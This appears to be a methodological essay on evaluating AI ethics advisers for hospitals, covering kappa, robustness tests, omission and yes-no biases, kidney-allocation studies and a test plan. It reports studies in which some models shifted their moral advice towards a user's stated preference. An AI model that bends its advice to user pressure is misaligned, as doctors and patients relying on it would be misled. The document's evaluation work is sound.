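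Agreement with the public can show that a policy would be acceptable to the people who pay for it and live under it. This matters more for allocating kidneys than for one woman's refusal. The survey also has to cover the people the policy affects. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that language models tend to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of other nations, so a hospital can't replace a survey of its patients with a model's estimate of their views.

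The woman herself can say whether the advice fits her values. Her answer has more authority than any panel's on the treatment of her own body, but much less on whether another patient should get the hospital's last two units of blood. The man on dialysis cannot answer, so testers would have to rely on his daughter.

Testers can also compare the advice with a doctor's view a week later, after discussion. Agreement would show that the doctor agrees with the advice on reflection. Since the advice may have shaped that view, the doctor should write down a verdict before seeing the advice.

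### Agreement beyond chance

Verdict agreement is the share of cases in which a system and a reference group give the same answer. For METHAD, it was 75%. Such a figure can mean little, because much of the agreement may be due to chance. Suppose an adviser and an ethics committee each say "treat" in 70% of cases, and their answers are unrelated. Both would say "treat" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and "do not treat" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree in 58% of cases.

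Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 75% agreement, kappa is (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.40. This means the adviser's agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. METHAD's test lacked a simple baseline, a program that always outputs "treat". That program would agree with the committee in 70% of cases but have a kappa of 0.

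Kappa treats all disagreements alike, so testers also need to know what kind they are. In 200 cases, the same percentages give this table:

| | Committee: treat | Committee: do not treat |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser: treat | 115 | 25 |
| Adviser: do not treat | 25 | 35 |

The adviser matches 82% of the committee's verdicts for treatment but only 58% of its verdicts against. If the 25 cases at the top right were refusals by competent adults, no hospital could use the adviser.

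No one can expect a system to agree with people much more than people agree with one another. For *PrinciplismQA* (2025), a test of medical ethics for language models, three clinical experts independently graded 480 answers. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly, was 0.67. An automated grader reached 0.71 against the experts' average score, which the paper treats as slightly better than human consensus. However, averaging the experts' scores evens out some of their individual differences, so the average is easier to match than any one expert's scores.

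The results in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) can mislead in a similar way. Three people from a pool of five judged each of 500 short moral scenarios, and pairs of judges agreed 88.1% of the time. Three commercial models matched the majority verdict in 88.3% to 88.9% of cases. Despite the similar percentages, the reported kappas of about 0.76 for the people and 0.85 for the models make the models look much better.

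Most of that difference comes from the correction for chance. The human kappa implies chance agreement of about 51%, which is reasonable for questions with two possible answers. The models' kappas imply about 22%, perhaps because the calculation pooled differently named answers from five kinds of question. If chance agreement were 51% for both, the models' kappa would be about 0.77. If pairs of people agreed 88.1% of the time, each person must have matched the majority in about 94% of cases. That figure is raised by counting each person's own vote in the majority, but the models may still have matched the majority noticeably less often than people did.

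### Reasons behind the same verdict

Two advisers can agree about one case for reasons that would make them disagree about another. Suppose a frail but competent man refuses an operation. One adviser recommends against operating because the man refused, and the other because the operation would probably fail. If surgeons develop a safer operation, the second adviser will recommend it even if the man still refuses.

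Machidon and colleagues therefore also asked the people and the models for their reasons, which they chose from fixed lists in three of the five kinds of question. For everyday wrongs, the list had ten principles, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises and telling the truth, and each judge, whether a person or a model, could pick several. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that two judges both chose by the number that either chose. It averaged 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two of the commercial models. So people often gave different reasons from one another, and differed modestly more from the models, whose reasons were most similar to each other's.

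People and models differed most clearly in how they classified excuses. In one scenario, someone who should pay cash at a toll booth says, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the people classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classed it as morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38% of their choices) and the commercial models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%). The models' answers to the toll booth scenario seem to reflect the wrongness of the theft rather than whether the excuse cancelled the duty to pay.

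They also cited promise-keeping much less than people did, although it was the principle people cited most often for excuses. A hospital adviser with the same gap might give the right verdict about a patient's treatment but overlook a promise the doctor had made to the patient.

The five annotators shared a broadly Central European background, so their reasons are a narrow standard. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, so testers should also vary the details of the case. If a model's stated reason for advising against the operation is that the man refused it, testers can remove the refusal and see whether the verdict changes.

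### Noticing what matters

Most test cases are short, and nearly every detail in them matters morally. Whoever wrote the case has already picked out the relevant details, which is part of moral reasoning. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found only one that gave models a raw stream of information from which to pick out the relevant features, and only three that tested whether models could tell when they needed more information.

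Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, ran two experiments to see how much this help affects the results. In the first, six language models and a group of non-philosophers responded to 12 published moral scenarios by picking out the relevant features, weighting them, giving reasons, reaching a verdict and identifying what further information was needed. Another 590 people compared pairs of answers. None of the models did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four.

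The second experiment used 12 unpublished scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded language. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the non-philosophers at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done slightly better than the non-philosophers in the first experiment, but in the second its Bradley-Terry score was 0.35 below theirs on a logarithmic scale, which means raters would prefer its answer to a non-philosopher's about 41% of the time.

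Professional philosophers did no better than other people in the second experiment, though the raters were members of the public and may have missed what an expert would notice. The comparison favoured the humans, because the researchers picked the best human answer to each scenario but used each model's first answer. They did this in both experiments, so it doesn't easily explain why the models did worse relative to humans in the second.

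All six models are now old, and newer ones may notice more, but the design is still useful because a hospital can copy it. Instead of summarising the refusal of a transfusion, testers could supply several pages of notes in which a nurse mentions that the woman's husband threatened to leave her if she accepted blood. A model that overlooks the threat fails the most important part of the test, even if it discusses autonomy fluently.

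### Irrelevant changes and user pressure

A good adviser's verdict should change when a relevant fact changes and otherwise stay the same. Researchers can test for this without knowing which verdict is right. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) reports 48,000 simulated conversations with four models on 200 dilemmas, each with one reason for acting and one against. One of the four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also scored all the advice, including its own, from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

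| Change to the conversation | Should the advice change? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user talks about the weather | No | No detectable effect |
| The user adds a relevant fact | Yes | Average shift of up to 0.66 in everyday dilemmas |
| The two reasons swap places | No | 13–22% of verdicts reversed |
| The reasons come in separate messages instead of one | No | 10–24% of verdicts reversed |
| The user states a preferred answer | No | Average shift of 0.04 to 0.13 towards the user for three models |

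The order of the reasons significantly affected the average score only when they came in separate messages, in which case the later reason counted for more. A doctor who mentions the daughter's wishes last might therefore get different advice from one who mentions them first.

The published analysis does not include how often a model changed its verdict when the conversation stayed the same, so some of the reversals could be random. The consistent advantage of the later reason suggests that many were not. People also sometimes changed their answers when the kidney surveys repeated a question.

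The effect of the user's view was small on average but reached 1.5 points in individual cases. The fourth model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not shift significantly towards the user. But in dilemmas about AI systems, it also shifted very little when the user gave it a new and relevant reason to act. A test of resistance to pressure should therefore include facts that ought to change the advice. The speaker's role also matters, because a senior doctor's opinion should not sway an adviser much, while a patient's opinion about her own treatment is one of the facts the adviser should consider.

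Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements, which relied on such questions, do not hold up.

### Omission and yes–no biases

Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing over acting. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models have a stronger omission bias than people. They first compared four models with 285 people on 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. According to Dolan, the models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, even when acting might help more people.

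In the same study, the models showed the tendency to answer "no" mentioned in the section on language models, while people showed no such bias. Both biases appeared again in an experiment with 474 more people and logically equivalent versions of each dilemma, and in another with everyday conflicts from Reddit.

The yes–no bias is clearly a fault, because an adviser that answers "no" both to "Should we continue dialysis?" and to "Should we stop dialysis?" has contradicted itself. Omission bias is harder to judge because many deontologists think that causing a death is worse than allowing one, so a preference for inaction may reflect a defensible principle. It is also unclear which choice counts as inaction for the man on dialysis. Testers could describe the dialysis once as continuing unless the team stops it and once as ending tonight unless the team renews it. If the advice favours the outcome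 that requires no action each time, it probably depends on the wording.

Reversing a question does not show what causes a yes–no bias. Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that the verdict, the answer word and its printed position vary together in such questions. A model that answers "no" both times might favour the word "no", the second position in "yes or no", or disapproval. Testers can separate these causes by also printing "no or yes" and by offering answers such as "continue" and "stop".

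In a final study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases, while the version without that training and a third trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. This suggests that the biases came from teaching the model to give answers people like. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, Cheung and colleagues wrote that the preferences of lay people and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

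### Humans and models on kidney dilemmas

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave language models the same choices between patients that people had faced in earlier surveys. In 14 comparisons, the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. The models usually agreed with the majority when only age or drinking differed. They agreed with it less often on dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents.

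The models' priorities differed more from people's when considerations conflicted. In the survey by Freedman and colleagues that ranked eight patient profiles, people generally put age ahead of drinking, while many models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health, whereas people sometimes chose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer.

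Models and people agreed closely when one patient was better on every feature. They often differed on the difficult comparisons from the study by Boerstler and colleagues. In those cases, the models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to waiting time. An average over easy and difficult cases would hide this disagreement.

People also disagreed with one another far more than each model's answers varied between runs. Across the 14 comparisons, 17% of human answers differed from the majority choice, but only 0.2% to 6% of a model's answers differed from its own most common choice. This is partly because the 60 runs came from one program rather than from 60 different people. The adviser should report public disagreement to a doctor, but imitating it by choosing at random would not help.

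Testers cannot tell whether a program matches human moral reasoning by measuring only how often its verdicts agree with people's. If 60% of people favour patient A, a program that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A program that picks A in 60% of its answers matches the spread of opinion exactly, but agrees only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

The researchers then let people and models flip a coin instead of choosing. People used this option fairly evenly across the comparisons, while the models rarely used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but much less than people. Replacing the coin flip with "I need more information" or "Both patients are too similar" made little difference overall.

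Further training improved how often the models were undecided, but did much less to improve which cases they were undecided about. The researchers trained four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested them on ten new choices from each person. When flipping a coin was not an option, accuracy rose from 54–58% to 69–77%. A decision tree, a simple chain of questions about the patients, reached 78% with the same data. When flipping a coin was an option, the trained models were often undecided, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. A hospital should therefore check which cases an adviser leaves undecided, as well as how many.

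### Ratings of moral explanations

Some researchers ask people which moral explanation is better instead of comparing verdicts. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), US adults read ten pairs of explanations of why an act was right or wrong, one by a person and one by GPT-4, without knowing the source. They tended to rate GPT-4's explanations as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style and notes that the human explanations came from undergraduates.

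Later studies used a stronger human comparison, the ethics columnist Kwame Anthony Appiah. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes one in which 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but no more nuanced.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, reduced the difference in style between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's by showing GPT-4 an example of his writing. The ethics scholars and clergy on their panel preferred GPT-4's advice in 55.5% of comparisons, but there were too few comparisons to rule out an even split. In another experiment with 642 people, 72.6% preferred a human adviser before seeing any advice. Among those who read both pieces of advice, 53.2% preferred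 the human's when the sources were named and 46.3% when they were not.

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) found that people were less likely to agree with a judgement if they believed an AI had written it, whoever the real author was. Typing errors, length and words such as "I" influenced who they thought had written it. The study used old models from the GPT-3.5 family, but the finding about belief is more about the raters than the models.

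These ratings measure how good an explanation seems. Even a rating for "correctness" records only the rater's opinion, since the raters had no answer key. A rater with a mistaken view will probably rate a clear defence of it highly. An expert may do better, but only if they notice the mistake.

A hospital could find out how far to trust its raters by planting errors. Testers would change one sentence in a sound explanation, for example to say that staff may override a competent adult's refusal if the benefit is large enough. If the raters give both versions the same marks, their ratings are a poor test of an adviser.

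### When a system disagrees with people

A system that copies human judgements also copies their errors, so when a system disagrees with people, either may be wrong. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital, and about 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In a similar American survey published in 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. A program that recommended honesty in 1961 would have scored very poorly if tested against the doctors' judgements.

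Knowing how often a program disagrees with people does little to show who is right. In the example from the first section, people were right in 80% of cases and a program agreed with them in 90%. The program could be right in anywhere from 70% of cases, if every disagreement falls on a case that people got right, to 90%, if every disagreement falls on a case they got wrong.

A model that lacks a known human bias does not necessarily make better judgements. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make this point in the title of their paper, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. A model might avoid a human bias by ignoring something that matters, such as a promise. Testers therefore have to examine the cases where the model and people disagree, and they can use several kinds of evidence.

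Testing for consistency can expose an error even when nobody knows the right answer. If an adviser recommends respecting a patient's refusal when the doctor mentions it first, but overriding it when the doctor mentions it last in the same case, at least one of those answers is wrong. But consistent answers can all be wrong, like those of a doctor who believes every heavy drinker deserves less care.

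Factual accuracy is easier to check. If the adviser recommends more dialysis based on a 40% chance of recovery when the true figure is 5%, testers can correct the figure and ask again. If the recommendation then changes, its disagreement with the committee was about the facts. Sometimes the committee will have used the wrong figure, in which case the adviser's different recommendation was an improvement.

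Moral reasons need a different kind of test. Someone who rejects the verdict should raise the best objection they can find. Others should then consider whether the adviser's reason answers it and whether they would accept that reason in similar cases. This test helps only if the reason affects the verdict, and Snoswell and colleagues found no paper in their survey that had investigated whether it does.

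One proposal would replace the search for a single right answer with a test of reasonableness. A reasonable adviser reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes only understandable mistakes. This test suits questions on which thoughtful people disagree. But someone still has to set the acceptable range, and in 1961 most doctors might have set one that excluded telling patients they had cancer.

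The last kind of evidence is agreement after reflection. Committee members could reconsider the disputed cases after reading arguments for both sides, written in the same style, without knowing which came from the adviser. If they move towards the adviser's judgement, they may have recognised a mistake, or they may just have been persuaded, like the military cadets who followed two opposite recommendations in turn. As a control, testers could give the adviser's side the weaker arguments in some cases. Members who still move towards the adviser's judgement are probably not responding to the reasons.

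A departure that survives all of this deserves serious consideration, though it could still be wrong, because careful reflection may not reveal a prejudice that every committee member shares. Including former patients and people from outside the hospital makes a shared prejudice less likely.

### A test plan for a hospital ethics committee

1. Decide what the adviser is for and whose judgement should count for that use. Write down in advance any error that would rule it out, such as advising staff to treat a competent adult by force.
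2. Collect about 100 past cases that the adviser's developers have not used. Remove names, but keep the original notes, including irrelevant details. With 100 cases, a verdict agreement of 75% has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points each way.
3. Add at least 30 clear cases of the kind in which an error would be unacceptable. Even with no errors in 30 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%.
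4. Ask at least three people to judge each case alone, give reasons and say if it is too close to call, before anyone sees the adviser's answer. Repeat some cases a few weeks later to find out how often each person's verdict changes.
5. Run the adviser several times on each case. Report verdict agreement, kappa, agreement between the human judges, and the score of a program that always gives the commoner verdict. Count refusals to answer and list the errors by type.
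6. Change the order of the facts, the wording of the question and the opinion of the doctor who asks it. Then change a fact that should alter the verdict.
7. Review every disagreement for factual errors, weak reasons and possible human mistakes. Review a sample of the agreements too, because an error that the adviser shares with the committee will not appear among the disagreements.
8. Keep the adviser out of real decisions until it has passed, and repeat the tests after each update. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.
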